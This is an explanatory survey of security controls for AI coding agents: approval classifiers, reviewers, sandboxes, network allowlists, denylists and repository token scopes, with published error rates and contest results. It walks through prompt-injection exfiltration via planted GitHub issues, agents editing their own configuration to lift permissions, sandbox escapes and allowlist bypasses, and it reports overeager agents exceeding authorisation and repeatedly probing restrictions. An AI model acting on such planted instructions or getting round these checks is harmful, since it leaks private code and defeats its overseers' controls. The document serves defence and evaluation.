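Auto mode replaces most of these prompts with a classifier. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* set out the design in March 2026. Auto mode became the default on several plans in August, and by November interactive sessions on every plan started in it. An action goes through these steps:

1. The harness applies the user's own rules. A deny rule blocks the action and an ask rule brings up a prompt. A narrow allow rule, such as one for running the project's tests, lets it through. Auto mode suspends allow rules that are broad enough to run arbitrary code.
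2. Actions that only read, and edits to files in the working directory, go ahead without review, with a few exceptions such as protected files. The developer can inspect the edits later, because version control records them.
3. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools.
4. The classifier's first stage gives a quick yes or no, without reasoning, and leans towards blocking. Most actions pass and run.
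5. If the first stage objects, a second stage looks at the same information again, reasons about it, and makes the final decision.

The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the project's standing instructions for Claude. When Claude Code sends the request itself, it removes tool results and Claude's explanations. This keeps text planted in a web page or an issue from reaching the classifier directly, and keeps a hijacked or overconfident agent from arguing for its own action. If a stranger's comment persuades the calendar agent to post private code, the classifier never receives the comment, but it can still detect that the agent is about to publish code that nobody asked it to publish.

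The missing context makes some actions hard for the classifier to judge. For example, if the developer asks the agent to cancel "my job" on a shared server and the agent tries to cancel a job with a particular number, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked the number up or guessed it. Anthropic accepts this limitation in exchange for resistance to injection. When Anthropic gave the classifier more of the conversation, it performed worse on the company's test of overeager actions. Giving it only the tool calls produced the fewest misses, but it then blocked actions that the user had plainly requested.

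The classifier's rules are written in ordinary language, and Anthropic ranks them. Hard denials come first, and neither exceptions nor the user's consent can override them. Soft denials cover other dangerous actions, such as overwriting a branch's shared history. A listed exception can lift a soft denial. A user can also lift one by asking Claude for that exact action, but a request like "clean up the repo" is too vague.

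The built-in hard denial covers exfiltration, so a user who wants to send secrets or private code somewhere external has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. But the denial depends on the classifier recognising what the action does, which makes it a soft block in Brennan's sense. For actions that must never run, Anthropic recommends a deny rule in the harness, which applies before the classifier runs. It also recommends deny rules for limits that a user states in conversation, such as "don't push", because the harness may drop that message when it shortens a long session.

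For the calendar job, auto mode would by default let the agent push its changes and open the pull request. According to Anthropic, the classifier should block the pull request if it contains material from the private product, and stop the agent from merging its own work before a person approves it. Some defaults have loosened. In March, auto mode blocked pushes straight to a repository's main branch by default. By November, it allowed them in the repository where the agent was working, unless GitHub's protections prevented them or the content broke another rule.

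After a block, Claude receives a reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the approval prompts return. In an unattended run, there may be nobody to answer them. In March, Claude Code ended such a run when it reached the limit. Now Claude keeps working, although the blocked action still does not run. This is useful when the blocks are false alarms, but a concern when the agent has been hijacked.

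### What the classifier misses

Anthropic published error rates for both stages in March. False alarms are harmless actions that the classifier blocks, and misses are dangerous ones that it allows. In an overeager action, the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised.

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms in 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff's agents | 8.5% | 0.4% |
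| Misses among 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses among 1,000 synthetic exfiltration attempts | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes the product usable by reducing the number of blocked actions from about 850 of the 10,000 ordinary ones to about 40. But it also allows some actions that the first stage correctly blocked, so the miss rate for exfiltration roughly triples. A company that cares more about leaks than interruptions might prefer the first stage alone.

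Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate "the honest number" because those actions came from real sessions. It is also the least certain figure, since it represents about nine misses in 52 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not agreed to have its history overwritten. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

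Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, spent two weeks testing the classifier by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It then showed Anthropic some that the classifier had missed. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more context, such as whether a repository is public. Apollo tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught. Across both groups, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

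The results on the hidden attacks make it unlikely that Anthropic had only patched the examples it was shown. They are weaker evidence of how the improved classifier would perform against an attacker who studies it and writes new attacks. Nasr and colleagues recommend testing against such an attacker. Anthropic warns that 7% is not the miss rate on real traffic, since these attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

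If a hijacked agent made three independent attempts, each with a 7% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.93^3, or about 20%. This figure is only a rough guide because real attempts are not independent. A classifier that recognises an action once will probably recognise it again. The limit of three blocks in a row helps, but a dangerous action could still get through before anyone is alerted.

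*Measuring the Permission Gate*, a later study by outside researchers (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), found that auto mode missed far more on deliberately ambiguous tasks than Anthropic had reported on its own data.

### A reviewer at the edge of a sandbox

By default, OpenAI's Codex runs commands in a sandbox with no network access, where it can change files only in its workspace. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a reviewer that handles requests to go beyond those limits, along with tool calls that already need approval. Anything the sandbox permits runs without review. In a snapshot of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. Of the other 720, the reviewer approved 713 and denied seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of the denied actions and stopped to ask the user about the other three.

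With this arrangement, a reviewer's mistake matters only when the agent asks to cross the sandbox boundary, which is otherwise a hard block. The reviewer also has fewer decisions to make, but it never examines what happens inside the sandbox, including a bad edit to the library's code. Auto mode has a similar gap because it allows most edits in the working directory.

The two companies also disagree about what a reviewer should read. OpenAI's reviewer is another Codex agent. It receives relevant tool results and the main agent's visible messages, but not its hidden reasoning, and it can look things up before deciding. This makes it better able to check where a job number came from, but text written by a stranger can reach it too. Anthropic's test favoured hiding tool results and Claude's messages from the reviewer, but it added the two together rather than separately, and it measured overeager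 actions, not prompt injection. The result may not carry over to OpenAI's reviewer, which can investigate.

According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the reviewer can approve low-risk and medium-risk actions when the policy allows them. High-risk actions need enough authorisation from the user, and the reviewer always denies critical ones. If the review fails or times out, the action does not run. Three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, end the agent's current turn.

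In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and 99.3% of synthetic prompt-injection attacks that run outside code, expose secrets or upload data. Including destructive deletions and data tampering lowers the prompt-injection rate to 90.2%, although Trębacz and colleagues say most of the extra misses were not serious enough to block. These rates are not comparable with Anthropic's because each company wrote its own tests.

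Trębacz and colleagues report that in their attack exercises they found cases where someone could mislead the reviewer into approving a command. They were fixing those cases but did not expect this kind of system ever to provide firm guarantees. They also warn against relying on the reviewer to catch a model that hides its intentions, since such a model could make a harmful request look harmless or do its damage inside the sandbox.

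### OpenHands' analyser

The analyser in OpenHands rates the risk of the agent's actions, and a separate policy decides which ones need approval. The standard analyser, described in OpenHands' *Security*, adds a required field to the agent's tool calls, except those for read-only tools. In this field, the agent's own model estimates the call's risk as low, medium, high or unknown. Under the default policy, the harness asks a person to approve calls rated high or unknown and runs the rest without asking.

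Self-rating adds almost nothing to an agent's costs, because the model gives the rating while it writes the action. An analyser that makes separate model calls is slower, and Brennan noted in 2025 that it can as much as double an agent's costs. But self-rating is weak against prompt injection. If a planted instruction makes the model treat an upload as part of the task, the model may also rate the upload as low risk. Anthropic hides Claude's explanations from its classifier to avoid a similar problem.

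OpenHands' *Security & Action Confirmation* acknowledges that an attacker can manipulate the model, and offers additional analysers that use fixed rules. These look for known dangerous patterns, such as downloading a program and running it immediately. When several analysers run together, the harness uses the highest risk that any of them reports, so a low rating from the model cannot override a higher one from a rule. The rules cover only the patterns that someone thought to include. An analyser also cannot block an action by itself and can only lead the policy to ask a person, who may be tired, or asleep if the agent is running overnight.

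### Willison's reply

Willison responded to Anthropic's figures the day after it published them. He fully accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but pointed out that blocking 89% of dangerous commands lets 11% through. He worried more about prompt injection, where an attacker is trying to find the commands that get through. He had predicted a disaster in coding-agent security during 2026 and said he would love to be wrong, but he wanted more independent confirmation before believing that Anthropic had solved the problem. Trajectory Labs and Apollo Research are outside organisations, but Anthropic arranged both tests and published the results itself.

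Willison also doubted that any classifier could catch an attack hidden in a package that the agent runs while following a project's instructions. For example, the instructions might call for fetching some files with a helper package before running the tests. The command looks like ordinary preparation, but the package steals data when it runs. A better model would not help, because the harmful code is not yet on the machine and appears nowhere in the conversation when the classifier evaluates the command.

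A classifier could still block an installation because the package is unfamiliar. Auto mode does something similar. By default, it allows packages that the project already declares and blocks the agent from downloading and running outside code. But agents often have good reasons to install something new. The calendar fix needs a newer time-zone package, and the command doesn't show whether that release is safe. The classifier must either allow the package based on its source or block a legitimate part of the job. Even a declared package can turn out to be malicious, so the source is only a rough guide.

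Anthropic says in its documentation that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and should not replace review of sensitive operations. In March it conceded that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action, and in August it still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. An agent working alone has nobody to review those changes, so its operator would have to prevent it from making them or hold them until a person is available.

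## Sandboxes and network restrictions

A sandbox is a hard block in Brennan's sense, because it restricts a program's actions without judging whether a particular one is wise. It also helps against the attack that worried Willison, in which a package looks ordinary until it runs, because the same restrictions apply to the package's code.

### What the boundary covers

A program must send a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file, start another program or contact a server. A sandbox gives the kernel extra rules for one program's requests. Every program that the first one starts inherits the rules, so an agent can't get around them by writing a script and running it.

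Sandboxes usually restrict writing files more than reading them. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven coding agents and reports that on Linux, Codex makes the whole file system read-only and then opens the workspace for writing. A hijacked agent therefore can't alter the developer's other projects, but it can read a password stored elsewhere on the disk unless the user also restricts reading.

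Process rules hide other running programs from the agent, so it can't inspect or stop them. Network rules either block network access or send all traffic through a proxy, a separate program that checks each destination. The proxy usually enforces an egress allowlist, the only destinations the sandboxed program may contact.

Some files inside the workspace also need protection. OpenAI stops Codex from writing to its own settings folder and to Git's internal folder, even when both are in the workspace. Otherwise, a hijacked agent could edit these files to give itself extra permissions. *The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025) describes two such attacks, which the security researcher Johann Rehberger disclosed in August 2025. The coding agents Amp and GitHub Copilot each changed a configuration file and could then run commands that had previously needed approval.

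Software outside the sandbox can also make an escape possible if it trusts files the agent wrote. *Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported escapes that relied on a host component reading the agent's output.

### Operating-system sandboxes, containers and virtual machines

The lightest kind of sandbox uses features built into the operating system. Codex uses Seatbelt on macOS, Bubblewrap on Linux and restricted accounts on Windows. These sandboxes start almost instantly and let the agent use the tools already on the developer's machine. The sandboxed program still shares the machine's kernel, so a kernel flaw can let it escape the sandbox.

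A container gives the program its own set of files but shares the host's kernel. On Linux, containers rely on many of the same kernel features as Bubblewrap. Their main advantage for an agent is that they hold none of the developer's personal files unless somebody puts them there.

A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel. Software called a hypervisor separates it from the host, so an attacker who controls the virtual machine's kernel still has to find a flaw in the hypervisor to reach the host. A virtual machine provides the strongest isolation of the common options, but it takes more memory and is less convenient if someone wants the agent to work on files already open in an editor.

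Attackers have broken through all of these. A since-patched flaw in runc, the program that starts containers in many systems, let a malicious container reach the host's files, according to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers. At Pwn2Own Berlin, a hacking contest in May 2026, one contestant earned $50,000 for an attack on NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to graphics processors. Another earned $200,000 for breaking VMware's ESXi hypervisor and running code across the boundary between customers (Childs, 2026, *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026*). The organisers set the prizes, so the amounts are only a rough guide to how hard each attack was.

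There is little good evidence for ranking specific products, because researchers almost never test isolation systems against one another on a shared benchmark, as Rashidi found. The agent may also try to escape its sandbox. SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark in Rashidi's survey, put known kinds of weakness into containers, and capable frontier models could find and exploit them. This is a reason to keep container software up to date, but it doesn't show that models can escape a well-configured container.

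### Which agents have a sandbox

Barbaste and colleagues examined releases from July 2026. Claude Code's source is not public, so they used a circulated snapshot of it, which may differ from the current version.

| Harness | Isolation | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | Operating-system sandbox on Linux, macOS and Windows | On by default, with no network |
| Gemini CLI | Operating-system sandbox on the same three systems, or a container | Built in, with separate rules for each approval mode |
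| Claude Code | Operating-system sandbox with network restrictions | Only if the user turns it on |
| OpenHands | Containers, or remote and cloud workspaces | Depends on the chosen workspace |
| Mini-SWE-Agent | Docker, Singularity or Bubblewrap | Depends on the chosen environment |
| Hermes | Six options, including containers and remote machines | Nothing when it runs locally |
| Pi | Optional extensions | Nothing by default |
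| Mistral Vibe, OpenCode, Aider, OpenClaw | None | Nothing |

Five of the eleven harnesses therefore have no built-in isolation, and several others leave the choice to the user. A lack of staff at small projects doesn't fully explain this, since Hermes has about 642,000 lines of code and OpenCode about 578,000. Hermes focuses on scanning text for planted instructions, and it refuses a short list of catastrophic commands even when the user has turned approvals off. OpenCode analyses each command to work out which files it affects, but allows everything inside the project by default.

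Pi's developers deliberately left out a sandbox because, according to their documentation, a partial one "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary." The word can indeed mislead. In OpenCode's code, "sandbox" refers to a separate working copy of the project, which keeps edits apart but doesn't stop a program from reading the developer's passwords or using the network. Still, Pi has no security boundary unless the user adds one.

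A company can run any of these harnesses inside its own container or virtual machine. OpenAI suggests this for Codex when the host can't run its Linux sandbox, and publishes an example container with a firewall. But OpenAI warns that if the user then turns off Codex's own sandbox, a malicious project can steal anything in the container, including the credentials for Codex. It recommends this set-up only for trusted repositories. The calendar library would count as trusted because the company wrote it, but the stranger's issue and the new time-zone package would not.

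Before running a command, Gemini CLI removes environment variables whose names suggest a credential, such as those containing "token" or "secret", which leaves fewer credentials to steal. The filter depends on names and known formats, so a password under an unusual name could remain.

### Codex cloud works offline

OpenAI's cloud version of Codex runs each task in a container on OpenAI's machines. First, a setup script with full internet access installs the project's dependencies. Then the agent starts, by default without internet access. The setup script can use secrets configured for the environment, but Codex removes them before the agent starts.

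This order prevents much of the harm a hijacked agent could do to the company. By the time the model reads a stranger's text, the configured secrets have been removed and there is no connection through which to send private code. The remaining danger is during setup, when a malicious dependency would have access to both the secrets and the internet. The model isn't running then, so planted instructions can't influence it, but a malicious package can do harm without it.

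In the calendar job, the agent discovers that it needs a newer time-zone package only after it has started work, when it can no longer download anything. The developer could add the package to the setup script and start again, but that would interrupt an otherwise autonomous job. An offline agent also can't open the pull request or answer the reporter, so something outside the sandbox has to do both.

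The developer can instead allow internet access during the agent phase. According to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, the choices are a custom allowlist, a preset list of about 70 domains commonly used for dependencies, or the whole internet. The developer can also allow only request methods meant for fetching data. This prevents ordinary uploads, but a request to fetch a page can still carry private data in the page's address.

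OpenAI warns that an instruction planted in a GitHub issue could make Codex send the latest commit to an attacker's server, and it recommends pointing the agent only to trusted resources. A company can't follow that advice if its agent reads bug reports from the public.

On a developer's own computer, turning on network access for Codex does not turn on the proxy that enforces an allowlist. A developer who changes only the first setting therefore gives the agent an unrestricted connection. When the proxy is on, it looks up the address behind each permitted domain name and blocks private addresses. OpenAI says this check reduces, but does not eliminate, the risk from a name that changes its address between the check and the connection. Where attackers might control the name lookup, OpenAI recommends adding controls at a lower level of the network.

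### Copilot's firewall

GitHub chose a more open default for Copilot cloud agent, which runs in a temporary environment on GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service. A firewall limits the agent's connections, but GitHub turns on a recommended allowlist. The list covers package registries for many programming languages, operating-system packages, container registries, certificate authorities and hosts for downloading web browsers. The firewall always allows the hosts that Copilot needs to work with GitHub.

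With these defaults, an agent working on the calendar bug could install the time-zone package when it discovered that it needed it. If the agent tried to contact a host outside the list, the firewall would block the request, and Copilot would add a warning to the pull request showing the address and the command responsible. The warning can help a reviewer spot an attempted attack, although a harmless installation script can also trigger a warning.

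An organisation can lock these settings or let each repository decide, which is the default. It can also add its own destinations. An entry can cover a domain and all its subdomains, or only one folder of a site. Limiting the entry to a folder is safer on a site that many customers share.

GitHub documents several gaps:

- The firewall covers only processes that the agent starts through its command-line tool. MCP servers and the configured setup steps can contact anything.
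- It works only inside the GitHub Actions environment.
- A sophisticated attack may bypass it.

The firewall's lack of coverage for MCP servers matters most when an agent has many tools. If the company adds an MCP server that can fetch web pages, a hijacked agent could use that server to contact a host the firewall would have blocked, even though the firewall is working as designed. GitHub says that the firewall protects against common scenarios but should not be considered a comprehensive security solution.

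### What an allowlist lets through

An allowlist controls which computers the agent contacts, but not who owns the content on them. Cloud companies rent space to anyone, often under their own domain names. Two of Rehberger's 2025 disclosures relied on this. In one, ChatGPT could load images from a Microsoft storage domain where anybody could open an account and read the access logs. In the other, the preset list for Codex included a Microsoft cloud domain where anybody could rent a server. In both cases, an attacker could receive private data at an address on the allowlist.

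Removing one careless entry from an allowlist fixes one case, but the domains that developers use most are also shared by many users. OpenAI's preset list includes github.com, gitlab.com and google.com. Package registries accept uploads from the public by design. An allowlist that excluded all shared hosting would leave out most of what a programmer needs.

GitHub is the hardest site to restrict. The agent works there, so the allowlist has to include it, but strangers can also post issues there that the agent may read. The same domain serves the company's private repositories and everyone else's public ones, so a rule that lets the agent read a library it needs also lets it read an attacker's repository. If the agent's token can write to a public repository, the agent can publish private code there without contacting any forbidden host. Because the allowlist permits GitHub, preventing this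 requires limiting the token or checking each message the agent sends.

Rehberger published a vulnerability report nearly every day in the first half of August 2025, covering products from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, GitHub and others. Some vendors fixed the problems, but according to Willison, "an alarming number" did not do so within the 90 or 120 days they had been given. He thinks most of the missing fixes would have made the products much less useful. Google's agent Jules, for example, had unrestricted internet access, which helped it do research and install software but also made it easier for attackers to steal data.

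### Browsing and cached search

The calendar agent also needs to read about the file format, and the explanation might be on any website. An allowlist of official documentation fails if the explanation is only on a personal blog. Allowing every site solves that problem but lets a hijacked agent connect to any server.

Codex has a partial solution called cached search. By default, the agent's search tool returns results from a web index that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages. The tool is separate from the sandbox's network connection, so commands can stay offline while the agent does research.

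Cached search helps most against exfiltration. When an agent fetches a live page, the site's owner receives the request, including any private data in the URL. With cached search, the request goes to OpenAI instead. An attacker also can't put up a malicious page for one agent's visit and remove it a minute later, because the page has to be in the index first.

But an indexed page can contain a planted instruction as easily as a live one, and OpenAI says users should still treat the results as untrusted. Under the Rule of Two, cached search removes much of the outside communication from the research step but leaves the untrusted input. It may also miss recent pages, such as the notes for a time-zone package released last week. Users can switch to live results, and Codex does this by default when it runs with full access, which is the mode with the least protection if a page is malicious.

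### Blocking commands by name

Many developers rely on a simpler restriction, a denylist of commands that the agent must not run. The deny rules that Anthropic recommends alongside auto mode work this way. But these rules match the command's text, and an operating system usually has many commands with the same effect.

In *One Goal, Many Commands*, Chen and Lin (2026) measured how often this matters, using 1,709 denylists with a total of 13,332 rules from public GitHub projects that use Claude Code, Codex or OpenCode. They considered seven file operations, such as reading, deleting and copying, and assumed that a list's author wanted to prevent an operation if the list blocked at least one command that performed it.

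Their tool, ShellSieve, then looked for other commands with the same effect. A language model read each command's documentation and suggested ways to use it. ShellSieve ran each suggestion in a sandbox and checked the result, for example whether a marked file had disappeared. If the attempt failed, the model received the error and could retry up to five times. ShellSieve counted a gap only after confirming the effect, so the model's mistakes could not create false gaps.

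Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the relevant lists had a gap, depending on the operation. Popular projects sometimes did better, but even among those with at least 1,000 GitHub stars, the rate was above 44% for every operation. Less familiar commands were more likely to be missing from the lists. So were commands with several uses, probably because developers wanted to keep them for harmless work. Chen and Lin also found a gap in the built-in list of commands that Claude Code's auto mode must always send to the classifier, and reported it to Anthropic.

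The true rates could be higher, since the language model may have missed some commands. But some developers may have blocked a command only because it was a nuisance, without meaning to block every other way of doing the same thing. ShellSieve didn't test network operations, so the percentages don't estimate how many lists fail to prevent exfiltration.

To repair the denylists so that they prevent a file from being read, a developer would have to add an average of 217 commands, and the next program installed might require another. A sandbox can protect the same file with one rule, because the kernel applies it whichever command makes the request. Denylists are still useful for preventing accidents, where the agent uses the obvious command and isn't trying to get around the list.

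### Flaws in the agents themselves

A sandbox can't protect the developer from code that runs before the sandbox starts. Rashidi confirmed two patched flaws of this kind in Claude Code, both involving the dialog that asks whether the user trusts a newly opened project. The first, rated 8.8 out of 10 for severity, could let a project's code run before the user answered. The second, rated 7.5, could send data, including the user's Anthropic API key, to an attacker before the user confirmed trust. Rashidi also lists a patched command-injection flaw in GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio, rated 7.8.

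Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest run by Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, gave researchers a reason to look for more vulnerabilities by including a category for coding agents for the first time. Contestants had to attack through something they controlled, such as a web page or a repository, during ordinary use of the agent. The rules excluded jailbreaks that crossed no security boundary and attacks that worked only when the user had turned off permission checks. A successful entry therefore showed that the software around the model had failed in a mode the vendor considered reasonably safe.

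Childs reported the results each day. An entry that worked but used a flaw that was already known earned a smaller prize.

| Product | Entries | Worked, new flaw | Worked, known flaw | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Code | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude Desktop | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cursor | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Ten of the eleven entries worked, earning $205,000 in total, about the same as the single attack on ESXi. Users shouldn't be much reassured that the flaws in Anthropic's products were already known, because the attacks still worked on stage. According to Trend Micro's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026), other contestants had found some of these flaws for the same event.

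These results don't give a failure rate, because the contestants were experts who had prepared their attacks in advance, and people who found nothing had no reason to enter. They also don't show how many attacks defeated a sandbox rather than exploiting something else, such as a permission prompt, because Trend Micro was withholding the technical details until the vendors had time to respond. Trend Micro did describe two common causes. The agents build on developer tools that have gained dangerous abilities over the years, and they ask users to accept risks the users may not be able to judge.

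Vendors presumably fixed the flaws found in the contest, but researchers kept finding more. The Zero Day Initiative included coding agents again, under updated rules, in its Irish contest in October 2026. Contestants again exploited AI coding tools, among other products, and won more than $1.2 million in total (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Pixel 10 Exploits Earned Hackers $560,000 at Pwn2Own*).

### What strict limits cost

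Developers often turn restrictions off because they expect them to get in the way. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, measured how much they do. They gave 12 models, each with a suitable harness, the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work on the command line. Each model tried each task three times under each of these policies:

- Under the open policy, the agent had administrator rights and unrestricted internet access.
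- The second policy removed administrator rights and changed little else.
- The strict policy also limited the network to an allowlist of 205 domains, made system files read-only and blocked other ways of gaining privileges.

Under the strict policy, success rates fell for all 12 models, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and the average cost per task rose by 16% to 167%. Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in success rate but the largest increase in cost. Claude Sonnet 5 had the largest drop in success rate, and its cost rose by 21%.

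Part of that loss was unavoidable, because seven tasks required something that the strict policy forbade. On the other 82 tasks, the average success rate was 72.5% under the open policy, 66.9% without administrator rights and 65.1% under the strict policy. About three quarters of the loss on these tasks therefore came from removing administrator rights. Adding the allowlist and the other restrictions lowered the success rate by only 1.8 more points. That is encouraging for restricting an agent's network, although this allowlist was generous and another benchmark might give a different result.

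The agents rarely gave up when something was blocked. Most of the additional failures were runs that ran out of time or produced a wrong solution. Davidovich and colleagues read 200 restricted runs of two tasks and found that nearly all the extra cost came from workarounds, such as building a tool from source when the agent couldn't download it. Runs that hit the network limit averaged 10.5 blocked requests.

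Such persistence is useful when the agent finds a permitted way to finish the job, but it also means that an agent may test the boundary repeatedly without an attacker prompting it, and may eventually use even an obscure gap. The agents in the study received no explanation of the policy and saw only ordinary error messages. Explaining the restrictions through the harness might reduce the wasted effort.

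The study measured the drawbacks of the restrictions, not how well they would resist an attack, but deployed systems could copy one of its precautions. Before each run, automatic checks tried a series of forbidden actions, and the run went ahead only if every action failed. Such checks can catch a configuration error that leaves a supposedly isolated agent connected to the internet.

### What a perfect sandbox would still permit

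The calendar agent could write a bad patch even in a flawless sandbox that allowed connections only to GitHub and a package registry. The sandbox would allow a planted vulnerability just as it would any other edit in the workspace.

The agent could also copy part of the private product's code into the pull request or the reply to the reporter, because it needs access to both repositories to test and propose the fix.

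Blocking GitHub as well would remove the agent's direct route out, but the company still wants the patch. A person or another program has to take it out of the sandbox and publish it, along with any private code or hidden vulnerability it contains.

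## Repository permissions and checks on what the agent writes

The software that takes the finished patch out of the sandbox needs a GitHub token, and so does an agent that reads private code on GitHub. GitHub refuses any request outside the token's permissions, regardless of the model's output, so the token's scope is a hard block. Separate software can add a second block by holding the agent's comments and pull requests until it has checked them.

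### What a token permits

According to GitHub's documentation for agent tools, the owner of a fine-grained token first selects particular repositories or all of them, then sets access separately for each kind of content, such as code, issues or pull requests. The most damage the calendar agent could do depends on these choices.

| Permission | The most a hijacked agent could do with it |
|---|---|
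| Read the paid product's repository | Learn all of that product's code |
| Read every private repository | Learn all of the organisation's code, including projects unrelated to the bug |
| Comment on the library's public issues | Publish anything it has read |
| Push to a branch of the library | Publish anything it has read, and propose a harmful change |
| Push to the library's main branch | Put a harmful change into the code that users will install |

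A token's scope matters most when someone steals the token. In March 2026 the security company BeyondTrust disclosed a flaw in Codex, since fixed, that let an attacker steal the GitHub token Codex was using. A thief can use a stolen token from any computer, where the agent's sandbox and approval classifier have no effect but the token's scope and expiry date still apply.

The narrowest token for the calendar job would allow the agent to read one private repository and write to one public one. But the paid product's tests might load shared data from a second private repository, and with the narrow token the job would fail halfway. A developer who finds this in the morning will probably grant access to all the private repositories so that it doesn't happen again.

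Agents also often keep access longer than they need it. The agent needs the private product's repository only while it runs the tests, but a token issued for the whole job still gives access an hour later, when the agent is writing its public reply.

### Private reading and public writing

In May 2025 the AI security company Invariant Labs used GitHub's MCP server to demonstrate the risk of letting one agent both read private code and post in public. The server is Willison's clearest example of the lethal trifecta.

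Maple's *The Dark Side of "Just Hooking Up" AI Agents to GitHub* describes an attack on a developer who has a private repository and a public one that accepts issues. The developer asks an agent to look at the latest public issues and fix them. One issue contains planted instructions. The agent follows them, reads the private repository, and puts what it found there into a pull request on the public one.

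The check on whether the user may see the data passed, although Maple writes that the model skips it. The developer was allowed to read the private repository and to open a pull request on the public one. GitHub checked each request separately, and no rule covered the two together.

Narrowing the agent's permissions reduces the number of routes by which private text can leak. If an agent can read p private repositories and write to q public ones, there are p × q such routes. An organisation with 40 private and 10 public repositories has 400 routes under a token that covers everything, and one under the narrowest token for the calendar job. Splitting the permissions between two tokens would not help, because text read with one token can pass through the model's context and be written with the other.

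In its alert about the demonstration, *GitHub AI integration allows attackers to access private repository data* (2025), the security site BeyondMachines also told developers to limit an assistant to the repositories it needs. In the example, this would protect 39 of the 40 private repositories, but not the one that holds the paid product, which the agent has to read to do its job.

### Copilot cloud agent's limits

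GitHub closes even that last route for Copilot cloud agent by confining each task to one repository. Pull requests and comments in a private repository reach only people who can already read the code, and a public repository contains little that is secret. The drawback is that Copilot could fix the calendar library but not test the fix against the paid product.

Copilot pushes only to its own branches, so the main branch doesn't change until somebody merges the work. The person who asked Copilot for a pull request can't approve it. Without that rule, a developer at a company that requires a second person's approval could have Copilot write a change and then approve it alone.

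GitHub enforces these limits, so they hold whatever happens on the agent's machine. They can still fail. A company might connect an MCP server with its own, broader token, which would reopen the route between repositories. The second reviewer may also be as inattentive as the habituated reviewers Yu and colleagues studied.

### Permissions that follow the task

Some researchers would rather change the agent's permissions as the work proceeds. PORTICO, a research system, makes permissions revocable to address "lingering authority", meaning access that outlasts the subtask that needed it. Another proposal, elastic least privilege, lets permissions grow and shrink with the task. With either approach, the calendar agent could gain access to the paid product when the tests begin and lose it when they end.

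Revoking access stops the agent from reading more, but what it has already read stays in the model's context. The agent could lose access to the paid product and still quote the product's code in its public reply. To prevent that, the harness would have to also revoke the agent's permission to write publicly, or have the reply written in a new session that has never contained private text.

Granting access during the task is riskier than revoking it, because a hijacked agent will also request more access. A person or a model has to decide whether each request is justified. Relying on a person brings back the problem of approval fatigue, while a model will have a miss rate, like the classifier in auto mode.

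Terok keeps credentials in a vault the agent can't access and puts a gateway between the agent and its Git repositories. A hijacked agent has no token to steal, but it can still make any request the gateway's rules allow. GitHub has built a larger, similar system that anyone with a GitHub repository can use.

### GitHub Agentic Workflows

GitHub Agentic Workflows runs coding agents inside GitHub Actions. A team describes a job in ordinary language in a text file, with some settings at the top, and a compiler turns the file into a standard Actions workflow. Typical jobs are sorting new issues, investigating failed builds and updating documentation. GitHub opened the public preview on 11 June (GitHub, 2026). The full release followed on 28 October for Free, Team and Enterprise plans, according to *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability* (Rojas, 2026).

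Programs in an ordinary Actions job all trust one another, so any of them can read the others' credentials and contact any server. GitHub's *Under the hood* has an unusually explicit threat model, which assumes that an agent in such a job will try to read and write things it shouldn't and will misuse the channels it is supposed to use. GitHub therefore asks what an agent could still do after somebody has fooled it, rather than relying on a low attack success rate.

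GitHub's *Security Architecture* assumes that an attacker can take complete control of an untrusted container and make it do anything its privileges allow. It excludes attacks on hardware and cryptography, as well as covert channels, which hide messages in ordinary-looking activity. The trusted components are the operating system's kernel, the container software and three containers that hold the firewall, the API proxy and the MCP gateway.

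#### Where the credentials are

The agent runs in a separate container, and a firewall limits its outbound connections to an allowlist. It needs one credential to use a language model and another to read from GitHub, but its container holds neither, so a hijacked agent that searches its files should not find them. An API proxy adds the model credential to the agent's requests to the model. An MCP gateway starts the MCP servers in their own containers, and only the gateway has access to their credentials.

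A programming agent needs compilers and other tools, so GitHub makes the host machine's files visible inside the container, mostly as read-only copies, and covers selected folders with empty ones. GitHub describes this as a trade-off between security and usefulness. The agent could still read a password in a folder left uncovered.

Keeping a credential away from the agent prevents theft but not misuse. GitHub warns that the API proxy does not check which program is calling it, so any code in the agent's container can use the model through it. The gateway will also fetch a file for a hijacked agent if the token permits it. Hardy's compiler overwrote the billing file even though it never handed over its permissions.

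#### What the agent can read

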